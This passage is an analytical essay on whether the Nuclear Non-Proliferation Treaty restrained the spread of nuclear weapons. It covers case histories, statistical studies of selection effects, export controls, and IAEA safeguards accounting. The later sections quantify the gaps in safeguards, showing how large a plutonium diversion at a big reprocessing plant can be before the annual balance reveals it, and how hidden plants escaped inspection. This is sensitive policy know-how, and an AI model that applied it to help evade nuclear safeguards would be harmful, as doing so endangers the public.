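South Korea's history is similar but shorter. The United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country in 1971. President Park Chung-hee told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger described in History News Network's *Secret South Korean Nuclear Weapons Program Created Anxiety in Washington in Mid-1970s*. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, but Park's government kept seeking the technology for a bomb. It gave up a contract for a French reprocessing plant in early 1976. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that the United States threatened to break the alliance if South Korea did not stop.

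After South Korea ratified the treaty, it could build a bomb only by deceiving IAEA inspectors as well as Washington, but this did not change Park's mind. He gave less weight to the commitment he had just made than to the possible withdrawal of American troops.

### Sweden

Sweden had the industry, the scientists and a plausible enemy in the Soviet Union. Its supreme commander called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954, and the country planned reactors that could run on its own uranium and produce plutonium.

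Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb. The party's women's organisation campaigned against it, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off a decision that could have split the party. In 1958 parliament limited the work to "protection research", which was officially meant to defend the country against nuclear attack but also kept the option of a bomb open. During the 1960s the armed forces lost enthusiasm as they saw how much a nuclear programme would take from the budget for aircraft and other conventional weapons.

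American influence on Sweden was quieter than on Taiwan. The United States sold enriched reactor fuel cheaply on condition that buyers used it peacefully, which made a domestic fuel supply less attractive. Sweden was officially neutral, but its governments secretly prepared to receive Western military help in a war, which probably made it easier to do without a bomb. But historians have found no American ultimatum shortly before the decision, and the domestic debate was well under way before the superpowers began drafting the NPT.

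The Non-Proliferation Treaty made Sweden's decision against the bomb harder to reverse. Until 1968 Swedish governments had mostly postponed deciding whether to build one, and a later cabinet could have taken up the question again. By signing, Sweden renounced the bomb and agreed to let inspectors check its compliance.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, dates the weapons project from 1974 and calculates that the country took five years to produce a weapon. By the end of the 1980s South Africa had six, all using highly enriched uranium.

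F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and within months ordered an end to the programme. South Africa dismantled the weapons and joined the NPT in July 1991, but did not disclose that it had built them until March 1993. In December 1988 it had signed agreements under which Cuban troops would leave Angola and South Africa would leave Namibia. The Soviet Union was also withdrawing from the region. De Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, and he was about to negotiate an end to white minority rule. Some critics suspect that he did not want a black majority government to inherit the bomb.

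Because these changes came within about two years of each other, their timing doesn't show which of them led South Africa to stop. Technical difficulty wasn't the reason, because the programme had already succeeded. An ally's promise of protection wasn't the reason either, because South Africa had none. Potter quotes the political scientist Etel Solingen's conclusion that the absence of such a guarantee also played no role in the decision.

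South Africa had hidden six bombs, so it could not expect its neighbours to take its word that none remained. The IAEA provided an independent check, which neither pressure nor the government's own preferences could have done. South Africa declared its fissile material, and inspectors checked the quantities against the enrichment plant's operating records. Treaty membership also gave de Klerk a recognised way to present his country as a normal state.

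### Libya and the Khan network

Libya joined the NPT under Muammar Qaddafi in 1975, and Hymans dates its weapons project to 1970–2003. Its main supplier in the project's last years was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for the European enrichment company URENCO. Khan took this knowledge to Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold designs and equipment abroad. In 2004 he admitted to running a smuggling ring that had supplied at least three countries, according to the encyclopedia entry *Zippe centrifuge*.

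Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant and received blueprints for a bomb, but got almost nothing from either. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that IAEA inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates.

Libyan officials opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, and on 19 December Qaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* records that most of the equipment went to the United States.

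Libya had been trying since the 1990s to escape the sanctions imposed after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and it had little to lose by trading away a centrifuge plant that was still in crates. It therefore had reasons to disarm besides the fear of an Iraq-style attack, which supporters of the Iraq war credited. The seizure probably made denial impossible and hastened the end of talks that Libya had already begun. The treaty did not stop Qaddafi from buying the equipment, but after he gave it up, the treaty provided a standard for what Libya had to declare and inspectors who could check the declaration on behalf of countries other than Britain and the United States.

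### How much export controls delayed the bomb

Libya bought from smugglers because lawful suppliers would not sell it what it needed for a weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the main body coordinating such refusals. It was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments began meeting in 1975 and agreed a list of controlled exports in 1977. The group has no inspectors, and its members apply the rules through their own export licences.

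Supporters say these controls delay weapons programmes. A buyer who cannot get a licence has to find middlemen, pay more and risk receiving faulty parts. The attempt to buy can also reveal a government's plans, as it did when Taiwan approached the Belgian and French companies. Albright, speaking at the Wilson Center, argued that a centrifuge programme needs certain industrial materials as much as it needs expertise. According to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Iraq's programme turned to foreign suppliers in the 1980s because its managers knew they could not make parts for a modern Western centrifuge accurately enough.

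R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the controls now do much less than governments believe. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials, since the design has stayed the same while ordinary engineering has improved. He also warns that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect.

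MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen of the countries got centrifuges with staff and resources that many developing countries could now match.

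Kemp also draws on studies that the American and British governments had kept secret. One American study came from Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the company's finding that a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult" to build, even for a relatively underdeveloped country. Union Carbide added that such a country would need help from more experienced ones to build one quickly. This supports Kemp's view of what is possible, but also the claim that denying help causes delay.

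Many of the countries Kemp counts, including Sweden and Italy, never used their centrifuges to make a bomb. These countries had the technology, so being denied it was not what held them back. Their histories are weaker evidence that a poorer government could run thousands of centrifuges for years without anyone noticing. Iraq's case doesn't settle the matter either, because Iraq was trying to copy a more advanced centrifuge than the one in Kemp's argument.

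Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they still restrict advanced centrifuges and routes to the bomb that don't use centrifuges. They may also add to the difficulties of governments that already run research badly, such as Libya's. He recommends that governments put more of their effort into addressing the threats and the desire for status that make states want a bomb.

### Why secret programmes ran slowly

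Hymans finds that later bomb programmes took longer to succeed than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the technology had become easier. He lists 17 projects in which a country's leaders had clearly decided to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average.

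Hymans blames poor management for the failure of many later bomb projects. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers who can tell their superiors when something is not working. In the early nuclear powers, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, the experts had enough independence to do so. Many later projects belonged to states under personal rule, where leaders interfered in technical decisions and promoted loyal people over competent ones. Mao Zedong's rule posed the same risk in China, but the project's leader, Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from politics, and China tested a bomb nine years after starting. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to match India's 1974 test, but they did not produce a bomb, according to a review of Hymans's book published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). Many of the scientists Yugoslavia had sent to train in the West had preferred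 to work there.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. The 17-year figure averages only three cases, which took 5 years (South Africa), 18 (Pakistan) and 29 (North Korea). South Korea is counted as a failure, although it stopped because the United States threatened it, not because its engineers could not do the work. Hymans leaves out Sweden because it only explored the option. If Sweden counted as a project, the early record would no longer be perfect. He acknowledges that all such lists are unreliable but says the others he has checked show the same trend.

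He gives the NPT only limited credit for the slowdown, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s and projects were already struggling in the 1970s and 1980s. His best evidence is that the IAEA and Western intelligence missed the scale of Iraq's programme until 1991. This shows that detection was poor, but refused licences could still have set these programmes back, and badly managed projects, which relied most on imports, were probably the most vulnerable to them.

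Kemp and Hymans disagree mainly about how common bad management is. Kemp sees it as decisive in one or two cases, while Hymans expects it in most states likely to want a bomb. Libya fits both accounts. It had the parts and the blueprints but lacked competent organisation, which no supplier could provide.

### The case that most governments never wanted it

Demand-side theories hold that most governments never wanted nuclear weapons enough to pay for them, and so needed little restraining. These theories start from well-run industrial countries such as Sweden and Italy, because neither export controls nor bad management explains why those countries have no bomb.

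Solingen argues that a state's nuclear choices depend on who governs it. Ruling coalitions that rely on exports, foreign investment and access to world markets have more to lose from a weapons programme than leaders who depend on a closed economy. She tested this argument on nine states in East Asia and the Middle East, and Potter finds that it largely holds.

Her evidence also challenges the view that American protection was the main reason states renounced the bomb. If it were, their interest in a bomb should have risen when that protection looked doubtful. She finds little correlation between the two in Japan, which is usually treated as the model case. American and Soviet commitments to Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea did not lead those states to renounce the bomb.

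Hymans looks at individual leaders. In an earlier book he argued that only an unusual kind of nationalist decides to build a bomb, one who fears an enemy but feels equal or superior to it, and that few such people come to power. On this view, the NPT looks successful mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He adds that the weapon's indiscriminate effects make it useless for almost all military purposes, so states give up little by going without it.

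Demand-side theories also explain why forecasts of a chain reaction in the spread of nuclear weapons were repeatedly wrong. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested bombs, but most of their neighbours did not follow. Potter's project on 13 countries found little sign that one country's bomb would by itself prompt others to build their own.

Potter's research on the former Soviet republics partly supports the economic theory. Ukraine's leaders mostly feared economic collapse and separatism in Crimea, which nuclear weapons could not prevent, and they knew that keeping the weapons would cost them foreign capital. Economic concerns were less closely linked to Kazakhstan's decision to give up its weapons. The theory fits Belarus worst, because its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons immoral and unnecessary.

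Solingen's theory has difficulty explaining Taiwan and South Korea, because both built their growth on exports and still worked on a bomb. Solingen argues that they chose to stay non-nuclear before they ratified the NPT, but the American papers show suspect work for 18 years after ratification in Taiwan and for perhaps three in South Korea. Her supporters could plausibly reply that the two governments gave in because they depended on foreign markets, but this explanation still requires a foreign power willing to threaten them. The best explanation seems to be that most countries never started because they did not want a bomb, and that these two stopped because they were pressured.

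The treaty may also have shaped what governments wanted. Maria Rost Rublee, who studied Japan and Egypt, argues that the NPT changed how their leaders valued the bomb. The treaty also created funded offices whose staff had an interest in restraint. Solingen examined some of the same cases and thinks practical economic motives usually came first. If Rublee is right, the treaty caused some of the restraint that looks like governments' own preference.

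The treaty's appeal could also weaken. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling to states without full inspections, although India had the bomb and had never joined the NPT. Officials from several countries that had joined fairly recently told Potter privately that they would have hesitated if they had expected the exemption.

### Chosen cases and missing papers

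Researchers choose cases in which something happened. Taiwan attracts historians because its government defied Washington for years and the dispute is recorded in diplomatic cables. A country that joined the NPT in 1970 and never considered a bomb has no reversal to study and no files to declassify. A country that dropped the idea early because it feared inspections may look the same. The histories of five countries that started work are therefore weak evidence of the treaty's effect on the many that did not.

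The surviving records are also biased towards some explanations. Most of the evidence on Taiwan and South Korea comes from American archives, which record each American demand in detail but contain much less about what Chiang or Park discussed with their own advisers. This makes American pressure easier to see than domestic doubts such as Wu's. De Klerk's government destroyed much of the South African programme's paperwork before disclosing the programme, so historians rely heavily on what officials said later, when they had reasons to make the decision look good.

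Potter's main objection to Solingen and Hymans is that the 13 states they draw on together are suggestive but too few to establish that the NPT had only a marginal effect. He would find their argument more convincing if they had tested it on a broader set of countries in the years after the treaty took effect.

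## Statistical studies of whether the treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons

Potter wanted a test on more countries, and statistical studies provide one. Most use a table with one row for each country in each year, known as a country-year. The row for Libya in 1980, for example, records whether Libya belonged to the NPT, whether it was seeking a bomb, how rich it was and whether it had recently been at war. Researchers check whether bomb programmes are rarer among members. However, states chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the start.

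### How selection can look like an effect

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 want a bomb and 80 do not. Half of the 20 will start a programme whatever treaties exist. When a treaty opens for signature, most of the 80 join and most of the 20 stay out.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| States that want a bomb | 4 | 16 |
| States that do not | 70 | 10 |
| Programmes started | 2 | 8 |
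| Share that start one | 2.7% | 31% |

Treaty members can start fewer nuclear weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty has prevented none. Suppose that most members don't want nuclear weapons, and that of the 20 states that do, 4 are members and 16 are not. If half of each group starts a programme, the total is ten, and it would be the same without the treaty. Members as a whole could still start programmes at less than a tenth of the rate of non-members. Comparing only the states that want nuclear weapons would show that membership made no difference, but a researcher would have to know which states those are, and their governments have good reason to hide it.

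Selection can also make a treaty look weaker than it is. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of member: states that never wanted a bomb, states that wanted one but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and states where one government joined sincerely and a later one regretted it. If allies push many states that want a bomb into the treaty, members will be unusually likely to seek one, and a simple comparison with non-members will understate any restraint the treaty imposes.

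A related group of treaties, the regional agreements that create zones free of nuclear weapons, provides good evidence of selection. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied when the 109 eligible states ratified them. States with nuclear resources or a history of military conflict, which might make them want a bomb, were less likely to ratify. But selection did not always work in the same direction among threatened states, since those that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify.

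### Matching members with similar non-members

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2016) is the main attempt to correct for selection. It covers 1970 to 2000 and uses matching, a method meant to approximate a comparison of ambitious states with other ambitious states when nobody can observe ambition directly.

The researchers first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT in a given year, based on its other characteristics. They then paired country-years with very similar estimated probabilities, where one country had joined and the other had not. For example, two countries with a 60 per cent chance of membership could be paired if only one was a member. A member with a 99 per cent chance would be hard to pair, because almost no similar country stayed out. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched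 pairs to estimate how membership was related to seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons.

CSIS reports that the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members, almost six times the 1.14 per cent for members. If matching removed all the relevant differences between the two groups, the gap would be the effect of joining the treaty.

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their method probably did not remove all the differences between treaty members and other countries. Two countries can have similar incomes, enemies and alliances while only one has a president who secretly wants a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore ran a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden difference would have to be to overturn their result. According to CSIS, it would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their findings.

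A hidden difference between members and non-members could explain the published rates even if the treaty had no effect, but it would have to be large. Suppose that only governments that secretly want a bomb ever pursue one, that each of them has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in any year, and that the treaty has no effect. The published rates would then appear if 66.5 per cent of the matched non-members secretly wanted a bomb and only 11.4 per cent of the matched members did. That desire would have to be almost six times as common outside the treaty, among countries that looked alike on everything the researchers measured.

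A hidden difference that large is conceivable, because a government that wants a bomb has an obvious reason not to sign. A smaller difference could explain part of the gap. The result is therefore better evidence that membership had some effect than that it cut the risk by five-sixths.

### What the yearly rates imply over 30 years

Small yearly risks add up. If a state has the same probability *p* of starting a programme every year, its chance of starting at least one within 30 years is

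1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰

At the published rates, this gives about 29 per cent for members and 87 per cent for non-members. On the same assumption, a member would take about 88 years on average to start a programme, and a non-member about 15.

These figures are not realistic forecasts, because the risk differs greatly between states and the riskiest ones tend to start early. Suppose a third of non-members had a 20 per cent chance of starting a programme each year and the rest had no chance. The average in the first year would be about 6.7 per cent, as in the published estimate, but after 30 years only about a third of the states would have started programmes, rather than 87 per cent. Risks also change over time as governments fall, alliances weaken and neighbours test weapons.

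The members' rate of 1.14 per cent also cannot be the yearly chance that an ordinary member starts a programme. At that rate, 100 members would start about 34 programmes in 30 years. But Kaplow's 2013 conference paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts only nine states that were members at some point during a weapons programme since 1968. The estimate makes more sense for states with an above-average risk, which are also the ones where a treaty could make the most difference. It would also be higher than the rate of new starts if it counted every year of a programme, since a ten-year programme would then count ten times.

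The figures still show the relative difference between otherwise similar states and why a modest yearly restraint can matter. A state that puts off a programme for 20 years may have a new government or a new ally by then. But multiplying the 87 per cent chance by the number of countries in the world would not give a sound estimate of how many bombs the NPT prevented.

### Earlier results and a shortage of cases

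Fuhrmann and Lupu also reviewed 13 earlier quantitative studies. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Counting the studies on each side is a poor way to judge the treaty, because a non-significant result can mean either that there was no effect or that there were too few cases to detect one. The studies also examined much the same history, so they are not 13 independent tests.

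Researchers have very few cases to study. Kaplow counts 16 states, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, that had an active nuclear weapons programme at some time since 1968. Even with a data set of thousands of country-years, researchers have only those 16 histories from which to learn why states seek a bomb, and most of the data covers countries with no weapons programme.

Researchers also disagree about which weapons programmes to count and when they began, and with so few cases, one such decision can change a result. Kaplow started with a widely used list by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke and added Libya, whose programme he dates from 1970 to 2003. Libya was a party to the treaty for most of those years, so leaving it out makes the treaty look more effective. Kaplow also includes Sweden, which Hymans leaves out.

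In 2016, the political scientist Mark Bell re-examined the published predictors of proliferation and found many of them fragile, meaning that their apparent effects shrank or disappeared when he made other reasonable choices, such as controlling for different variables. Scholars have proposed many causes of proliferation, including rivalry, wealth, foreign nuclear assistance and type of government. These can be combined in so many ways that a researcher can find a model that fits 16 histories well but would not help to predict the next one. This problem affects studies that find the treaty worked and studies that find it did not, as well as the variables that Fuhrmann and Lupu needed for their matching.

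### Sanctions that deter before they are used

Selection also affects estimates of great-power pressure, the main alternative to the treaty as an explanation. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that American sanctions have mostly worked by discouraging governments from starting programmes. He argues that after new American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended on American trade or protection had too much to lose. The governments that still started programmes were mostly isolated, so sanctions could not hurt them much.

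If Miller is right, the record of imposed sanctions understates how well the policy works. Suppose ten governments are considering building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters eight, and the other two go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. Anyone who studies only the imposed sanctions will find two failures and miss the eight programmes that the threat prevented.

Miller's theory predicts that states dependent on the United States should start fewer nuclear weapons programmes after the late 1970s. Researchers can check this prediction, which makes it better than an assertion that deterrence cannot be observed. But in the same years suppliers tightened export controls and many more states joined the NPT, so the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

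His argument also applies to Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate. American pressure led some states, including South Korea, both to join the treaty and to forgo nuclear weapons. Unless the matching fully accounts for dependence on the United States, the estimated effect of membership may include some restraint that came from the alliance.

### How one state's violation affects others

Studies that compare members with non-members treat each state's decision as separate. Kaplow instead asks whether members respond to what other members do. He sees the NPT as a bargain in which each state gives up the bomb on condition that enough others do the same. States cannot be sure who is cheating, so they judge from the treaty's recent record. When that record gets worse, the states that were least willing to comply should be the first to reconsider.

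He tested this on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five nuclear powers. He counted a state as a violator if it had an active weapons programme, even if the IAEA's board never found it in non-compliance. He measured the treaty's record as the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. His models also controlled for wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed rivals and allies, and involvement in IAEA technical projects.

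Members were more likely to have a weapons programme when the number of violators had been rising. The difference was marginal for most states, but states that already resembled past violators were about 25 percentage points more likely to seek a bomb when the number of violators had been rising slightly than when it had been falling slightly. This trend mattered only when at least a quarter of members allowed full IAEA inspections. That fits his theory, because a lack of reported violations is reassuring only if someone is looking for them.

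The main alternative explanation is that states respond to threats from their neighbours, not to the treaty's record. Kaplow's best answer is a version of the test that counts only violations outside a state's own region, and the association remained. This version also removes a flaw in the basic measure, in which a state raises the count of violators by starting its own programme.

Another of his checks is weaker. He found that when violations were rising, members were over 25 percentage points more likely than non-members to seek a bomb, and he takes this as a sign that members were reacting to the treaty's record. But his measure of violations counts only members' weapons programmes, so a rise means by definition that more members are seeking weapons, whatever their reasons.

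His sample of about 5,000 country-years is also less informative than its size suggests, because in the basic model the trend in violations is the same for every state in a given year and so has only 43 values. Several states started programmes in the early 1970s, when India was preparing its test and the United States was reducing its forces in Asia. Events like these could affect many states at once and produce the same pattern even if no government was watching the treaty's record.

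Documents give his theory some support. Japan reviewed its nuclear options in 1994 and 1995 and decided against a bomb, citing among its reasons the damage a bomb could do to the non-proliferation system. Kaplow developed the argument further in a book, again using Japan's history and statistical tests (Kaplow (2022), in *Compliance*). If he is right, a violation does harm beyond the one programme it involves, and a state's yearly risk depends partly on how well other states comply.

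### Whether the data can answer the question

The most serious objection is that no amount of this kind of data can reveal the treaty's effect. CSIS places the problem among what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call "fundamentally unidentified questions". A randomised experiment would assign some states to the NPT and keep others out. But governments decide for themselves whether to join, and the same hidden wishes influence both that decision and whether they build nuclear weapons. More accurate data on income or wars would not separate the treaty's effect from the effect of those wishes.

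Even perfect matching would estimate only how joining the treaty affects a state in a world where the treaty already exists. It would not estimate N₀, the number of nuclear-armed states in a world without the treaty. The treaty may also restrain non-members, for instance by reassuring them that their neighbours will stay unarmed or by making suppliers more cautious. Kaplow's results suggest that states do influence one another in this way. If the treaty does restrain non-members, comparing them with members understates its total effect.

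Future data will not help much, because almost every state has now joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel already have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan, the only other state that has never joined, is not a good match for countries such as Japan or Brazil. The useful comparisons come from the decades when many states were still deciding whether to join.

Uncertain evidence can still rule some things out. Fuhrmann and Lupu's sensitivity test implies that, for selection to explain their 2016 result, nuclear ambition must have been far more common among non-members than among similar members. Country histories can help check this. Taiwan, South Korea and Libya all joined the treaty and kept working towards a bomb, which makes an extreme version of the selection argument less plausible. CSIS calls the 2016 study the most credible statistical answer so far but accepts that nobody can be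 sure the relationship is causal.

A better answer might come from a statistical instrument, meaning something that made some states more likely to join the treaty but had no other influence on whether they pursued nuclear weapons. Good instruments are hard to find. American pressure, for example, pushed states to join but also directly discouraged them from building weapons.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT and the IAEA should be judged partly by whether they expose violators, since neither can stop them. The usual statistics count every violator as a failure of the treaty, even one that inspectors caught. This is a fair complaint about how people assign blame to institutions. But exposure is useful mainly because it allows other governments to act, so judging whether the whole system kept states from getting the bomb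 still requires counting programmes and weapons. Peh and Park's evidence is a case study of North Korea, so it does not provide a new estimate of the treaty's effect.

### Treaties in general

If treaties usually worked, we would have more reason to believe the favourable estimates for the NPT. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) examined the general record and put their answer in the title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They carried out a systematic review, in which researchers set rules for finding and selecting studies in advance so that they do not simply pick the ones they like. Hoffman's own account on the website Democracy Without Borders says the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail for the team to combine their numerical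 results, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other fields, including human rights and the environment, mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results in those fields. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by influencing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes.

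These findings give some reason to doubt that the NPT, which contains no penalties of its own, would have worked without outside pressure. But powerful states have punished some violators, so the treaty has been enforced more in practice than its text provides for. If Miller is right about sanctions, that enforcement also deterred governments that were never punished.

However, the review is a weaker guide to arms control than to trade. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the impact of only a tiny fraction, presumably favouring those with good data. Kaplow noted in 2013 that quantitative research on compliance had concentrated on economic institutions and largely neglected security. Security is harder to study partly because bomb programmes, unlike tariffs, are secret.

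The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem. Governments are more willing to accept penalties in a treaty when they already expect to keep its rules, which may partly explain why treaties with strong enforcement do better. Adding the same penalties to a treaty whose rules governments want to break might make them comply, but it might also make them refuse to sign.

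## What inspectors found and what they missed

The consultants of 1946 expected a system of inspecting national plants to fail, and the IAEA has now run such a system for about fifty years. Its inspectors have kept good track of most of the material that governments declare, but they have been much worse at finding hidden plants.

### How safeguards work

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Its government declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, uranium mills and some waste sites, and sends the agency each facility's design. Inspectors compare the building with the design during and after construction, because an undeclared pipe or door could let the operator remove material unseen.

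The government then reports how much material each part of a plant holds, receives and ships, and inspectors visit to check the figures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes much of this work as simple. Inspectors count containers, read serial numbers and tip cans to test their weight. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories.

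A government could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors therefore make quick checks on many containers and precise measurements on a random selection. If one container in ten in a large store is missing material, the chance that *n* randomly chosen containers are all full is 0.9ⁿ, so 22 precise measurements give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that is short. The agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection with the most sensitive material.

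Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that reveal whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact and the recordings show no movement, the last measurement still holds.

Finally, the agency balances the books for each area of the plant:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a store starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 60, it should hold 90. If inspectors find 88, two kilograms are unaccounted for. In a store of intact fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. At a plant that processes liquids and powders, the records almost never balance exactly, because every measurement contains some error and material collects in the equipment.

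The IAEA decides how large a loss matters by using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses during manufacture. Critics cited by Baker think they are too high and that a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should detect such a loss. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives it as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals roughly follow the time a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. But if the material is already metal, the IAEA estimates that a state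 could do this in seven to ten days, much less than the one-month goal.

### The limits of accounting

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the measurements at a plant that size have an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the annual balance has a standard error of 80 kilograms. Even when nobody has taken any plutonium, the recorded and measured amounts will often differ by tens of kilograms.

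Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms, will sound falsely 5 per cent of the time. For the alarm to sound with 95 per cent probability, the real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is 33 significant quantities. If someone took only 8 kilograms, the alarm would sound about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if nobody had taken anything. Lyman, a scientist at the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a similar estimate of 246 kilograms for Rokkasho, which Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990.

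Taking a full inventory every month would lower the smallest detectable loss in that month to about 22 kilograms. But the operator would have to keep stopping the plant or estimate what was still in the pipes. A badly calibrated instrument would also repeat the same error each month, so a thief who took a little each month could still hide a large total.

Lyman gives an example of this uncertainty from a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Powder stuck to the plant's equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The operator refused to cut open the equipment until a campaign group made the shortfall public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced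 the shortfall to less than 10 kilograms.

At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked fuel solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The loss went unnoticed for eight months, although the operator had said that it tracked material in nearly real time. The plant's accountants noticed the problem before the safety staff did, but far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

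Surveillance and design checks are meant to cover this gap. The theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium may not stand out from the measurement errors in the annual balance, but the thief has to get it out of the building. Inspectors who know every exit can watch them all with cameras and radiation detectors. Measurements are still needed because a camera cannot tell a real fuel assembly from a good dummy. Neither method helps if the plans omit an exit, so inspectors also check the building itself.

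Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, but war broke out before it could finish. The lack of known diversions is weaker evidence for large plutonium plants, where inspectors might not have noticed a small diversion. But the governments known to have cheated mostly avoided inspected plants and built others in secret.

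### Iraq, North Korea and the search for hidden plants

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and elsewhere. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

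The 1946 consultants had worried that inspectors might overlook a factory that used an unfamiliar process. Iraq mainly used electromagnetic separation, a familiar process that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. The inspectors' ignorance of the technology mattered less than how rarely they went anywhere Iraq had not declared.

Baker reports two common explanations for why the negotiators of the early 1970s accepted such a large gap: they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and they thought few countries could build all the necessary plants on their own. Baker cautions that experts usually offer little documentary evidence for these explanations.

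North Korea was the first serious test after Iraq, and this time the inspectors caught the violation themselves. When inspections began in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors sampled its equipment and waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium, half of it in about 14 years, so the americium in a sample indicates how long ago North Korea separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several separations, so North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted.

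The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused and in 1993 announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States, and those talks led to a freeze on its plutonium production in 1994. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty the next year. The inspectors' discovery probably helped delay North Korea's bomb by about a decade but did not prevent it.

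The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to begin a reform programme in 1993. Inspectors had mostly checked whether a government's declaration was correct, and now they also had to check whether it was complete. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed fresh consent from governments. For those, it adopted a model agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which each government can accept or refuse.

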